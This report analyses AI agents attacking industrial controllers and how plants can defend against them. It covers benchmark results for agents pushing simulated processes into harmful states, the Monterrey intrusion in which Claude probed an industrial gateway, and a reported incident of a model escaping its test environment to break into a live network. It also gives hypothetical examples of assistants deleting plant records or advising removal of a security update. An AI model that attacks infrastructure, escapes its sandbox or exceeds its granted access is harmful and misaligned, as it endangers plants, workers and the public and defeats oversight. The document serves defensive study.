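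Many values in a controller's memory, such as the number of hours a pump has run, have no effect on the machinery. The controller may accept and confirm a new value for one of these while the machinery runs as before. A false value on a display does harm only if a person or program acts on it. Intruders who falsified the fuel levels on tank gauges at US petrol stations caused no physical damage, according to Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026).

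Other values matter, but the controller overwrites them almost at once. Suppose the water is above its setpoint, so the program keeps the tank's inlet valve closed, and someone writes "open" to the output that drives the valve. The program recalculates this output on every pass, so it writes "closed" again a few milliseconds later. If a pass takes 10 ms and an open valve lets in 20 litres a second, at most 0.2 litres get in, which raises the level by 0.1 mm. Even less would get in through a real valve, which takes much longer than 10 ms to open and would hardly move.

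A changed setpoint usually persists, because the controller's program reads the setpoint but doesn't calculate it. If someone raises a water tank's level setpoint from 1.5 m to 2.5 m, the controller fills the tank to 2.5 m and keeps it there until an operator or another program writes a new setpoint, even if whoever changed it has disconnected.

### Five minutes to the brim

A setpoint of 2.5 m doesn't make the tank overflow. For that, the inlet valve has to stay open whatever the level, for instance because the valve has jammed or the level sensor is stuck. Suppose this happens to a tank with a larger inlet than in the earlier examples, so that 20 litres a second flow in while 10 flow out. The level *h* rises at a rate equal to the net flow divided by the tank's floor area *A*:

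d*h*/d*t* = (*q*_in − *q*_out) / *A* = (0.020 − 0.010) m³/s ÷ 2 m² = 0.005 m/s.

The water level rises 5 mm a second, so it goes from 1.5 m to 2.7 m in 1.2 / 0.005 = 240 seconds. At 2.7 m, the trip level, a separate safety device should shut off the inflow. Without one, the water reaches the brim at 3 m after 300 seconds in total. An agent that checks the plant every ten minutes, as in Joo and Kim's trials, might not notice until the tank had overflowed.

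The effect of the same open valve depends on how much water is flowing out. If none is, the level rises twice as fast and reaches the brim after 150 seconds. If 20 litres a second flow out, the level doesn't rise. An attacker who wants a particular result therefore has to know what the process is doing as well as which value to change.

### Six stages of an attack

PLCBench, Zhou and colleagues' test of agents against real controllers and simulated processes, also measures how far each attack got. The agent received the controller's address, a short description of the process, and an objective such as keeping a tank more than 85% full for 30 seconds. It had general programming tools, could check the state of the process, and was limited to 100 actions and one hour.

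The four controllers came from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi. The researchers ran every combination of controller, process and model three times, for a total of 240 runs.

They also left each controller alone for an hour beforehand to confirm that the process didn't develop problems by itself. Then they ran a script with the method for communicating with the controller and the values to change already built in. It achieved every objective in less than six minutes each time, so an agent's failure couldn't be due to a broken test bench or an impossible task.

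After each run, software applied fixed rules to the network traffic, the log of the agent's actions and a record of the process sampled ten times a second. It did not use the agent's own account of what it had achieved.

| Stage | Runs that reached it (of 240) |
| --- | --- |
| Found the service through which the controller communicates | 191 |
| Read data from the controller | 142 |
| Wrote a value that the controller accepted | 141 |
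| Wrote a value that the control program uses | 137 |
| Kept the process in an abnormal state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Achieved the full objective for 30 seconds | 75 |

In 98 of the failed runs, the agents never read any data. In another 62, they changed a relevant value but didn't achieve the objective. In only five did they read data without changing a relevant value. An agent that could read data from a controller could nearly always write to it too, because the researchers had deliberately left the controllers writable.

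The control programs were small, so finding a relevant value was also easier than it would be in a large plant. If the researchers had counted accepted writes as successes, they would have reported 141 successful attacks instead of 75.

### Differences between models and controllers

The overall success rate of 31.3% hides a large gap between the models.

| Model | Runs with a relevant write (of 48) | Runs that achieved the objective (of 48) | Controller–process pairs with at least one success (of 16) |
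| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.5 | 40 | 38 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29 | 15 | 10 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 23 | 9 | 4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 22 | 8 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23 | 5 | 3 |

GPT 5.5 accounts for just over half of all successes. It succeeded in 38 of the 40 runs in which it made a relevant write, while the other four models together succeeded in 37 of 97. Its successful runs took a median of 38 actions to achieve the objective. But it succeeded in all three runs for only nine of the 16 pairs, so an attacker couldn't rely on it to work the first time. Stronger models have come out since, and the average across these five is a poor guide to what the newer ones can do.

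The choice of controller mostly affected the early steps, in which the agents had to find the controller's service and read data from it. They read data from the Siemens controller in all 60 runs and from the Schneider in 58. They found the Beckhoff's service every time but read data from it in only 12 runs. They found the Mitsubishi's service in only 12 runs and read data in all 12. The agents achieved the objective in 26 runs on the Siemens, 32 on the Schneider, nine on the Beckhoff and eight on the Mitsubishi.

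GPT 5.5 achieved the objective in all nine runs in which it read data from the Beckhoff controller, and in six of the seven in which it read data from the Mitsubishi. The low numbers for these controllers therefore don't mean that they protect a process better. Zhou and colleagues think an unfamiliar protocol slows an attacker down, but they advise against relying on this. They tested only one controller per protocol, so they can't say how much of the difficulty came from the protocol itself.

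Another 60 runs used a software controller with a single common protocol. The agent made a relevant write in all 60 and achieved the objective in 30 (50%). On the real controllers, agents achieved the objective in 55% of runs with a relevant write. The easier connection let agents reach the process in more runs, but did not make them more likely to achieve the objective after reaching it.

In a small additional test on the software controller, the researchers scattered the relevant values across unusual addresses. The models still found at least one of these values in all 14 runs, but achieved the objective in only three. The test used only the hardest process and didn't cover all the models evenly, so it provides little evidence about the size of the effect.

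### Holding a process in a harmful state

After changing a relevant controller value, the agents still had to work against the controller's normal program and built-in protections, and their success depended on the process being controlled.

| Process | Harmful objective | Built-in protection | Successes after a relevant write |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single tank | Level above 85% | Drains the tank at 90% | 25 of 34 |
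| Heater | Temperature above 130 °C | Switches to cooling above 135 °C | 20 of 36 |
| Heated tank | Level above 85% and temperature above 60 °C | Drains the tank above 90%, or earlier if the level rises fast | 19 of 34 |
| Four linked tanks | One upper tank above 85%, the other between 45% and 60% | Stops both pumps when an upper tank exceeds 95% | 11 of 33 |

In each case the harmful range begins below the point at which the protection acts. For the heater, for example, this left the agent a window of 5 °C. At full power the simulated heater crosses that window in less than three seconds, so an agent had to find a setting at which the temperature would settle within it.

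The heated tank is harder because its goals for water level and temperature conflict. Fresh water enters at 15 °C, so filling the tank cools it, and a fuller tank takes longer to heat. When the level gets too high, the protection opens the drain but can leave the heater on. It has no rule for a tank that is both very full and very hot.

In the four-tank process, each pump feeds one upper and one lower tank, and the upper tanks drain into the lower ones. Both upper tanks start at 25%. An agent had to raise one of them far above normal and bring the other to a level that looked ordinary. In 14 of the 33 runs with a relevant write, the agent didn't produce even five seconds of abnormal levels.

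The single tank was probably the easiest because it has only one level to control and, as the published equations show, its protection stops too early. The drain opens when the level reaches 90%, but normal commands resume as soon as the level falls below 90%. If those commands are still to fill the tank, the water hovers around 90% and the objective stays fulfilled. The heater's protection, by contrast, keeps cooling until the temperature is below 110 °C, which ends the harmful state.

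### Process feedback helps attackers too

The readings that a legitimate agent uses to check whether its command worked also help an attacker's agent correct its mistakes. Zhou and colleagues tested this by giving the attacking agent additional readings in 90 runs on the Siemens and Schneider controllers, leaving out the single tank, and comparing these with the 90 matching runs from the main experiment. The additional readings included heater power, pump states and summaries of recent changes, but didn't reveal any addresses or any part of the control program.

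With the additional readings, the share of runs with a relevant write that succeeded rose from 44.2% (38 of 86) to 64.0% (57 of 89). The agents could already read data in all 90 runs of the main experiment, so the improvement came after that stage.

GPT 5.5 succeeded in all 18 runs without the additional readings and all 18 with them, so it had no room to improve. With the readings, the other four models went from 20 successes to 39, out of 72 runs each time. More than half of this gain came from the heated tank, where successes rose from 13 to 24 out of 30 runs, probably because an agent that has to balance two quantities gains more from seeing how they respond to each other. The figures for any one model are rough because each combination was run only three times.

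Plant owners can't just remove these readings, because operators and legitimate agents need them. Zhou and colleagues suggest keeping detailed monitoring data separate from permission to write. At the tank, one program could monitor the flows and the valve position without being able to change anything, while the maintenance agent that proposes setpoints receives only the level. An attacker who took over the maintenance agent would then have less information about the process. GPT 5.5's results suggest that this would slow down a weak model more than a strong one.

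### From the test bench to a real plant

PLCBench shows that an agent on a controller's network can work out how to control an unfamiliar process and push it into a state that someone else has described as harmful. It doesn't measure damage. A tank of the size used here would be 85% full at 2.55 m, which is below its trip level, so nothing would spill.

Besides giving the agents a head start inside the network, the test made their task easier than a real attack in several ways. No operators watched the process, and no independent safety system could stop it. The only protections ran inside the controller program that the agents were manipulating. The agents also had a separate view of the true state of the process, whereas an intruder would have to find those readings in the plant's own systems.

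The task was also harder because the agents had to follow rules that a real attacker would ignore. They weren't allowed to replace the controller's program, restart it or overwrite a value continuously, and they could perform only ten read or write operations a second.

The simulated processes are fast as well as simple. With its inlet open and its drain closed, the single tank goes from 50% to 85% in about eight seconds, roughly 27 times as fast as the tank in the calculation above. Few operators could react in that time, so the absence of operators may have mattered less here than in a slower plant. But slow processes are harder to learn by trial and error. In a chamber like Joo and Kim's, with a time constant of three hours, only about 28% of a temperature change would have happened in the hour the agents had.

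An agent that already works in the plant avoids much of the difficulty. The tank's maintenance agent has a working connection and a tool named `proposeSetpoint`, whose description gives the unit and the range. If planted text misleads this agent, it doesn't face the obstacle that ended 98 of the 240 runs. However, it can send only what its tools allow, whereas the agents in PLCBench could try any value the controller accepted.

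### Knowing what will break

PLCBench also specified the state its agents should aim for, but an attacker who wants to destroy equipment has to know what the equipment can't withstand. The best-known example of such an attack is Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010. It targeted the Iranian uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spun at very high speed.

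*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) divides an attack like Stuxnet into three layers: the ordinary computers through which the malware spreads, the industrial controllers it manipulates, and the physical weakness it exploits. Stuxnet exploited the fragile rotors of the plant's centrifuges. An early version tried to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. Separate controllers would have opened valves to relieve the pressure, so the attackers also had to keep those controllers from detecting the rise, probably by altering the pressure sensors' calibration. Meanwhile, the operators' screens showed a 21-second loop of normal readings.

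A later version changed the speed of the rotors instead. It raised the speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. About a month later, it slowed the rotors almost to a standstill and then sped them up again, taking them through speeds at which they vibrate and can break.

All this required detailed knowledge of one particular plant. Langner points out that a small change in its layout could have made the pressure attack useless, and that Iran did later change the number of centrifuges in each group. How much damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* describes Stuxnet as a possible cause of an unusually large number of failures, but the centrifuges often broke even without an attack.

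Green, Krotofil and Abbasi (2017), in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks*, call this kind of knowledge "process comprehension". They collected it on a small test bench with ordinary industrial equipment and found that no single device provided all of it. A copy of the control program from an engineer's computer had comments explaining which valve a line referred to, while the copy in the controller could consist of bare addresses. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would also have to falsify what the local screen and the remote control room displayed. The researchers doubted that people with few resources and only public tools could do all this.

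PLCBench weakens part of that argument. Its agents had public tools and no labelled program, and they learned what the values did by changing them and watching the process. *PCaaD*, a 2021 paper, had already addressed automating process comprehension, but the PLCBench agents worked out the process as part of a general task, without software designed for the purpose. However, they didn't have to avoid detection, and an operator might well notice an intruder changing values to learn what they do.

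An attacker who can change a controller's values still needs to know what will destroy the machine. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) calls this knowledge the scarce ingredient, citing an intruder who ruined a food plant's compressors by flooding them with liquid refrigerant. The article infers from the result that the intruder understood refrigeration. That may be right, but Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant* reports that the setpoints and safety limits were also wrong, so the intruder may have changed everything within reach.

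Language models could make this knowledge less scarce, since they can explain in general terms how a compressor or a boiler fails. Knowing how a particular plant fails also requires knowing its equipment, layout and current operating state. In 2013, Langner expected that attackers would eventually turn the method behind Stuxnet into algorithms. The agents in PLCBench carried out part of such an attack by manipulating a controller until the process responded, but the researchers chose the harmful state for them.

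## Attackers who use agents against industrial sites

PLCBench's agents started on the controller's network and already had its address. A real intruder usually starts on the internet or in the victim's office network and has to find the controllers first. Two investigations have documented attackers using AI for this work in Mexico and the United States. Neither reports an effect on a physical process, although agents have got much further in laboratories.

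### The water utility in Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of official data and civilian records. One victim was the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Gambit Security, a research firm, recovered a large amount of material from the intrusions and asked Dragos, which sells security products for industrial plants, to help analyse the attack on the utility. Dragos' report *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

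The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write, test and correct the tools, and used OpenAI's GPT models to process the collected data and produce structured output in Spanish.

The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and had Claude survey it. Claude found a server that was an industrial gateway, which passes data between the control systems and the office and lets staff monitor and control equipment. Although the attacker had told Claude nothing about industrial systems, it recognised the gateway's purpose within hours and rated it an important target. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation and tried a long list of likely passwords on the login page. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had entered the control systems. As far as anyone knows, the pumps and the water were unaffected.

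The title of Small Wars Journal's *Dragos Documents First LLM-Assisted Strike on Water Infrastructure in Mexico* (2026) overstates what happened. The case is new because the attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment and little knowledge of it. The model identified the gateway, which a data thief working by hand might have missed.

### Scripts for Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) issued advisory AA26-231A, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. It describes attackers who use internet scanning services to find poorly protected programmable logic controllers (PLCs). They then use AI to write scripts that can read and change a controller's memory, and disguise these scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The targeted models include safety controllers, the kind of device that the Triton malware attacked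 in 2017.

The agencies report that the attackers have read from and written to controllers, but the advisory records no effect on a physical process. It lists injuries, damaged equipment and lost production only as possible consequences. The agencies think the attackers are probably still exploring sites and testing tools to prepare for later disruption. Even so, these attackers came closer to affecting a physical process than the intruder in Monterrey did.

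The role of AI was also different. In Monterrey, Claude carried out much of the intrusion step by step. The US agencies say that AI wrote the scripts, which can then run without a model. They don't report that an agent chose the targets or ran the scripts, and they don't explain how they know that AI wrote them. The advisory also doesn't name a culprit (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*).

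Siemens replied that the advisory describes no new vulnerabilities, only new ways to exploit controllers that owners have misconfigured or run insecurely, according to Smart Industry's *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs*. The agencies agree that the weaknesses were already known. But these weaknesses include serious flaws in the controllers themselves, and the agencies urge owners to install Siemens' patches as well as correct their own settings.

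Other attackers did disrupt water utilities that summer. Greig reports that two weeks before the advisory, dozens of utilities in at least 12 US states had reported intrusions, allegedly by Iranian groups targeting PLCs. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* describes recent attacks on US water suppliers in which intruders changed the network addresses of exposed controllers and set passwords on them. Several suppliers could no longer monitor their equipment, and some of it shut down. Neither article mentions AI in these attacks, so the attackers may have needed little more than a controller they could reach.

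### Moving an exploit to another controller

Forescout, another security vendor, tested whether AI could help attackers exploit software flaws in controllers. Most attackers who reach a controller take the easier route of misusing its normal functions, for instance by writing a new setpoint. The most powerful exploits let attackers run their own code on the controller. Forescout's researchers already had such an exploit for one WAGO controller. They asked Claude to adapt it to a similar controller, and gave it a copy of that controller's software and a real device to test on.

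Claude succeeded, but only with a lot of help. It spent its first sessions on false leads and produced an exploit that didn't work. The researchers switched from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.6 (both well behind current models), told it to ask for help when it was unsure, and showed it where the flaw was. After Claude solved the main problem, it took only 12 minutes to write two working demonstrations that made the controller send harmless network messages.

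The researchers then asked Claude to turn this into a program for controlling the device remotely. One of its attempts accidentally overwrote part of the controller's permanent memory and destroyed the device. That would be a failure for an attacker who wanted lasting control, but not for one who only wanted to stop a machine. Forescout concludes that an authorised agent taking a wrong action on a physical system is a more immediate risk than an agent deciding to attack one.

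The last stage of work on the exploit took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model fees, or about $63 an hour. These figures exclude the earlier sessions, the researchers' time and the cost of the controller, although ITPro presents them as the figures for the whole exploit.

Forescout concedes that the same researcher could have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI, and with the controller intact. It expects this to change as models need less help, because AI could then adapt exploits to many kinds of controller at once. Suppose adapting an exploit to one model of controller costs *F*, and *n* controllers of that model with the same software are within reach. The development cost per target is then

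*F* / *n*,

which comes to about $5.36 for the model fees if *n* is 100. But an exploit that a human expert wrote can also be copied for nothing. AI makes a difference only if it lowers *F*, and in this trial it probably raised it.

### From the office network to a robot arm

Booz Allen, a US consulting firm and defence contractor, ran a faster and more successful trial in October 2026. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the most capable models achieved all eight attack goals the firm had set in its laboratory and moved a robot arm within minutes. SecurityWeek reports that getting from the compromised perimeter to the control network took just over 16 minutes.

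The robot arm was real, whereas PLCBench simulated its physical processes. But the laboratory was isolated from any working plant, and the 16 minutes don't include the time needed to break through the perimeter. Reaching all eight goals also doesn't mean that every attempt succeeded, so a plant owner can't infer from it how often such an attack would fail. In Monterrey, Claude took hours to identify the gateway and never got past it. The later models are stronger, which may explain part of the difference, but a real network also contains a lot of equipment irrelevant to the attacker's goal.

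Booz Allen's earlier study, *The Offensive Frontier* (September 2026), covers the office part of the route in more detail. In it, 18 models attacked a defended office-type network without human help. Booz Allen scored them from network and security logs, so a model got no credit for claiming success. The table shows the furthest each model got.

| Furthest stage | Models (of 18) |
| --- | --- |
| Administrator control of the network | 4 |
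| Moved on to further computers | 4 |
| Obtained passwords or other credentials | 2 |
| Established a stable presence | 1 |
| Got in, but no further | 6 |
| Did not get in | 1 |

Only Claude Mythos completed the intrusion without starting from a stolen login. Claude Sonnet 5 got no further than entry on its own, but Claude Sonnet came close to Mythos's performance when Booz Allen connected it to better tools and a memory. A ranking of models tested without such additions can therefore understate what an attacker could do with them.

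By the end of October, three of 30 models had reached the top level, according to an update from Booz Allen (2026). The new leader, Claude Opus 5, gained full control of the test network in every attempt, with and without a stolen login.

Every leading US provider in the update restricts using its models for autonomous attacks, and some models refused Booz Allen's requests. These restrictions don't cover models that people run on their own computers. One such model, the Chinese GLM-5.3-Flash, scored 70 for carrying out an intrusion, compared with 86 for the best US model. Plant owners can't rely on providers' restrictions, though they may still deter casual attackers.

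Booz Allen has a commercial interest in these findings. ExecutiveBiz reports that the company released the September study alongside Vellox Labs Guile, a product that uses false clues to lure attacking agents away from real systems.

### A competition and a simulated water plant

CAI, an agent from Alias Robotics, finished in the top ten of Dragos's 2025 industrial security competition. Competitors had to solve problems involving PLCs, operator screens and industrial protocols. Alias Robotics' *Dragos OT CTF 2025* gives the time as 24 hours and the cost as €1.44, presumably for running the model. The company sells CAI, so the page is also an advertisement.

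The result shows that an agent could compete with human specialists at such problems in 2025. But competition organisers make sure that each problem has a solution, whereas an intruder in a real plant may search for a way in that doesn't exist. The difference between €1.44 and Forescout's $535.74 also shows that a single price is a poor guide to the cost of an attack.

Defenders can use the same abilities. In the summer of 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the US used Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that this took far less time than it would have by hand, which could let a utility rehearse more attacks and find its weak points before attackers do. It also reports that when one of the tools the researchers had supplied failed, Claude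 noticed and switched to another known technique. This adaptability is useful in a rehearsal, but it also means that blocking one technique may not stop an attacker's agent for long.

### What agents change for attackers

In Monterrey, AI gave the attacker knowledge and also saved time. Claude wrote the main attack program, which had 17,000 lines and 49 modules, and improved it whenever something failed. A second program, for controlling the compromised computers, went from basic to professional within two days. Dragos estimates that AI reduced days or weeks of tool development to hours. Defenders therefore have less time to detect a break-in on the office network before the intruder tries to reach the plant.

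Attackers' methods of getting in have changed much less. The techniques used in Monterrey were all publicly known, and the attackers described in the US advisory looked for exposed controllers with outdated software or default passwords. AI can find such controllers sooner, but scans won't find a controller that can't be reached from the internet. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warn that owners may not know their controllers are exposed, because outside contractors sometimes have remote access to them.

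A strong password also remains effective. Models can guess passwords that people tend to choose, such as the manufacturer's default or the site's name with a year, but they have no such advantage against a random one. Twelve random letters and digits allow 62¹² ≈ 3.2 × 10²¹ combinations, and an attacker who tried 1,000 a second would need about 100 billion years to get through them all. But a strong password doesn't help if the attacker steals it or uses a software flaw to bypass the login, as Forescout's exploit did.

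### Is the threat overstated?

Dragos argues that some of the public discussion has "amplified fear and hype". Its investigations had not found attackers using autonomous agents to compromise or disrupt industrial sites, and it thinks current models give attackers no new capabilities specific to industrial systems. The disruption at US water suppliers supports this view, since the attackers apparently did not use AI. Forescout's admission that its researcher would have been better off working alone also supports it.

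One reply is that attackers don't need new techniques if AI lets more people use the old ones. Dragos's own evidence supports this, because the Monterrey attacker reached an industrial login page without knowing much about industrial systems. Brian Proctor, who heads the industrial security-testing company Frenos, told Greig that the barrier "used to be expertise" and is now time. He also expects that causing physical effects will take little effort once attackers have finished their reconnaissance. PLCBench's results support that expectation only for GPT 5.5, since the weaker models usually failed at that last step.

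Dragos's assessment also dates from the spring of 2026 and covers only what investigators had noticed by then. Dragos could reconstruct Claude's role because Gambit had recovered so much material from the intrusions. An investigator who finds only a script on a controller can't easily tell whether a person or a model wrote it, so there have probably been more cases than are known. The US advisory and Booz Allen's industrial tests came after the assessment. Booz Allen cites an incident from July 2026 in which a model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live office-type network on its own. Neither Booz Allen nor Dragos describes a comparable case in a plant.

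Nearly everyone in this dispute has something to sell. Dragos warns against hype, but it also concludes that prevention alone is becoming less effective and that plants need network monitoring, which it sells. The US agencies sell no products, though their advisory names the Dragos Platform as one example of a suitable monitoring tool. The agencies also publish less evidence than the companies do.

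I find the reply more convincing about access than about damage. Agents already help intruders find industrial systems, and the laboratory results suggest that intruders will get into more of these systems. Whether they do harm depends partly on what they want. An intruder who came to steal records, as in Monterrey, gains nothing by overfilling a tank. A ransomware gang might, because a utility that can't run its pumps has more reason to pay than one that has lost some files.

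## Where agents may sit in the plant network

The intruder in Monterrey could try passwords on the water utility's industrial gateway because the office network had a route to it. Plant engineers try to remove such routes, or keep only a few that they can monitor. This slows an attacker's agent. It also limits the harm from a legitimate agent that someone has misled, because the agent can send commands only to machines it can reach.

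### Zones and conduits

The usual scheme for dividing a plant network comes from IEC 62443, an international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. IEC defines a zone as a group of equipment with similar risks and a conduit as the communication between two zones. Under the part of the series from the engineering society ISA (2020), the owner chooses a system to examine, divides it into zones and conduits, and then assesses the risk and sets a target security level for each one. The owner can then compare each target with the level the equipment can provide.

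The water tank's sensor, inlet valve and controller could form one zone. The separate device that shuts off the inflow at 2.7 m needs its own zone, so that an intruder who takes over the controller can't also disable the shut-off. The agent belongs in a third zone, and its conduit should carry only level readings and proposed setpoints.

A zone's target security level, from 1 to 4, depends on how skilled and well equipped an attacker it should withstand. A language model can supply an attacker with some of that skill. Owners who chose a low target assuming that only specialists would recognise an industrial gateway should reconsider it after the Monterrey case.

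Many plants place a buffer network, also called a demilitarised zone, between the office and the control systems. Programs on each side connect to servers in the buffer and never directly to the other side. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies from six other countries, recommends this for all data exchanged between the two sides. The buffer's servers need frequent updates because an attacker reaches them first. Staff can usually update them without stopping the plant, which they can't do with a controller.

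NCSC also wants owners to search the internet for their own equipment with the kind of scanning service that attackers use. The attackers in the August 2026 advisory found Siemens controllers this way. The search should cover every public address the organisation owns, including those it believes are unused, and ideally the connections that contractors provide. If the search finds a controller, the owner has to disconnect it, reconfigure it or put protection in front of it. The search can miss an unsecured radio link inside the plant, which NCSC also counts as part of the network's edge.

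### Outbound connections and data diodes

The NCSC recommends that the plant side open every connection, so that the firewall doesn't have to accept requests from outside. Data can still flow both ways over these connections. For example, when a plant computer downloads a file, a compromised server could send a harmful one.

A data diode is hardware that physically carries data in only one direction, so a wrong setting can't reverse the flow. This also means the receiver can't confirm that data has arrived. If a level reading gets lost, the tank's agent can't request it again. The sender should therefore number and timestamp each reading so that the agent can at least detect a gap or an old value.

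A diode doesn't check what passes through it, so instructions that an outsider has planted in a log reach the agent along with the readings. It also doesn't keep the plant's data secret once the data is outside. CISA and its partners warn that attackers can use collected operating data to plan a more precise physical effect. They consider engineering documents such as network diagrams and control logic especially valuable to attackers. The tank's agent needs the level but not the controller's program.

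Some plants install two diodes, one in each direction, and let software on the plant side process the incoming data. NCSC calls this an anti-pattern. Each diode works as intended, but together they form a two-way connection, and an attacker can exploit a flaw in that software. For high-risk sites, NCSC describes stricter systems in which hardware checks the structure of incoming data before any plant software reads it.

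### A network for the tank

In the following design, readings go out through a diode and proposals come back by a single path:

1. An archive inside the plant stores the tank's level every five seconds.
2. The archive sends each reading through a diode to a copy in the buffer network.
3. The agent, which runs in the office network or the cloud, reads the copy.
4. When the agent wants a different level, it sends a proposal to a request server in the buffer network.
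5. A program on the plant side contacts the request server every two seconds and collects any new proposal.
6. That program checks the proposal and writes an acceptable setpoint to the controller.

The first three steps follow NCSC's advice for sharing operating data. The agent never connects to the controller, and the plant's firewall accepts no requests from outside. But proposals don't pass through the diode, so the return path is only as safe as the software that handles them.

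That software's task is easier if the path is narrow. If a proposal is a single number from 0.5 to 2.5 m, in steps of 1 cm, there are only 201 possible proposals. An intruder who takes over the agent can choose any of them, including 2.5 m while someone is working inside the tank, but can't use the path to replace the controller's program, open the valve directly or search the controller's memory.

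A field for the agent's reasons would be convenient for operators, but it could carry almost any content, including hidden instructions for another agent that reads the proposals. NCSC prefers simple data formats for this reason, and advises owners to decode any encoded content and check that too.

The design also makes it easier to respond to a break-in. If the office network is compromised, operators can stop collecting proposals and keep the readings flowing out through the diode. NCSC wants plants to plan and test this isolation in advance. The controller would keep the last setpoint it accepted, which may have come from the intruder, so operators should check it as soon as they cut the connection.

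### Official limits on AI in the plant

CISA and eight other agencies published voluntary guidance in December 2025 that describes the common practice of running predictive models inside the plant and language models in the business networks. The guidance does not prohibit other arrangements.

The agencies give more definite advice on connections. They prefer designs that push data or summaries out of the plant without giving the AI system lasting access back in. For data going to business networks, they recommend one-way transfer and a staging area that keeps records for audit. NSA (2025) qualifies the preference for pushing data out in its own summary, which advises pushing data to a separate AI system "where appropriate".

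The agencies also advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions, citing safety and delay. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. With its larger inlet, the tank could go from a normal level to overflowing in five minutes. The agencies want every process that uses AI to be able to fall back on ordinary automation or manual control. If the AI only makes recommendations, operators can treat them like any other proposed change to the plant.

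Some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work, so a replacement part can open an unplanned route to the internet even in a carefully designed network. The agencies advise buyers to ask whether a product can run on site without constant access to the manufacturer's cloud, and to insist on being able to switch off its AI features.

### Zero trust and old equipment

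In a traditional network, machines behind the firewall often trust everything else behind it, including any program that gets through. Under zero trust, being inside the network doesn't grant access. The system checks each user, device or program based on its identity, the circumstances and the risk. Designers assume that an intruder has already got in and try to limit how far the intruder can go.

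CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the FBI and the US departments of War, Energy and State, explains how plants can use this approach. The agencies call segmentation one of the most effective controls but don't consider it enough on its own. People can bridge an isolated network with a USB stick, misconfigure a boundary or write overly broad access rules.

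The agencies also consider it "neither reasonable nor feasible" to apply office security methods unchanged. Many old controllers can't check who is sending a command, and an ordinary network scan can knock some of them offline. The agencies therefore move many of the checks to equipment around the controller.

| Zero-trust measure | Problem with an old controller | Substitute |
| --- | --- | --- |
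| Verify each user | It has one shared account, or none | A jump host, a hardened computer that all remote users must log in to first, with a second factor |
| Authenticate each message | Its protocol has no signatures | A gateway that sends the old protocol through a protected tunnel |
| Install security updates promptly | Updates require a shutdown | Fewer permitted connections, more monitoring, and filters that block known attacks |
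| Look for intruders on the device | It can't run security software | Passive monitoring of network traffic, which is fairly regular in a plant |

A tunnel protects traffic only as far as the gateway. Between the gateway and the controller, the old protocol is still unprotected. Any program on that stretch can send commands, so it is a bad place for an agent.

The agencies also adjust their priorities to a plant's needs. Inside the control network, they consider signing messages more important than encrypting them. If a certificate expires, messages that are still readable needn't stop the process. Operators must be able to get in during an emergency, if necessary through special accounts that bypass the normal checks. An agent should never have the password to such an account, and NCSC wants any use of one to trigger the highest alarm.

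Verifying identity does little to stop a misled agent, because the agent logs in with its own valid account. Permissions for individual data points in a controller help more, and CISA and its partners suggest setting read and write access separately for each one. The program that passes on the tank agent's proposals could then write the setpoint but not the valve output or the alarm limits. If the controller can't enforce this, a firewall that understands the industrial protocol can block the other write commands.

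### The assistant on an engineer's laptop

A network diagram shows computers and connections, but not the programs that people install. Suppose the tank's diagram places the only agent outside the plant, behind the request server. An engineer then installs an AI assistant on a laptop also used to program the controller. If the assistant can run programs on the laptop, it may be able to do anything the engineer can, including replacing the control program and thereby bypassing the limit of 201 possible proposals.

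MBT Magazine's *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT* explains that an AI assistant working within an engineer's logged-in session has the same access as the engineer. The article gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, an engineer asks an assistant to make a laptop faster, and it deletes large, apparently unused files, including production records on a shared plant drive. In the second, a technician can't connect to a remote engineering system after a software update. The technician removes the update on the assistant's advice, which restores the connection but also brings back a serious security flaw that the update had fixed. The second assistant needed no access to the plant because the technician made the change.

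The article reports no incidents. Krans and Idzikowski describe engineers trying out AI tools without company rules, which suggests that the situation is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how common it is.

The plant's defences have trouble detecting an unapproved assistant on an engineer's laptop because the firewall registers a permitted laptop and a valid account. A second login factor doesn't help much, since the engineer confirms the login and the assistant then acts in the same session. CISA and its partners want logs to record an AI system under its own identity, but the unapproved assistant's actions appear under the engineer's name.

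A better protection is the NCSC's "browse down" principle, under which the computer used for administration should be at least as trusted as the system it administers. A laptop that opens email and web pages doesn't meet that standard, so engineers would program the controller from a dedicated workstation on which they can't install an assistant.

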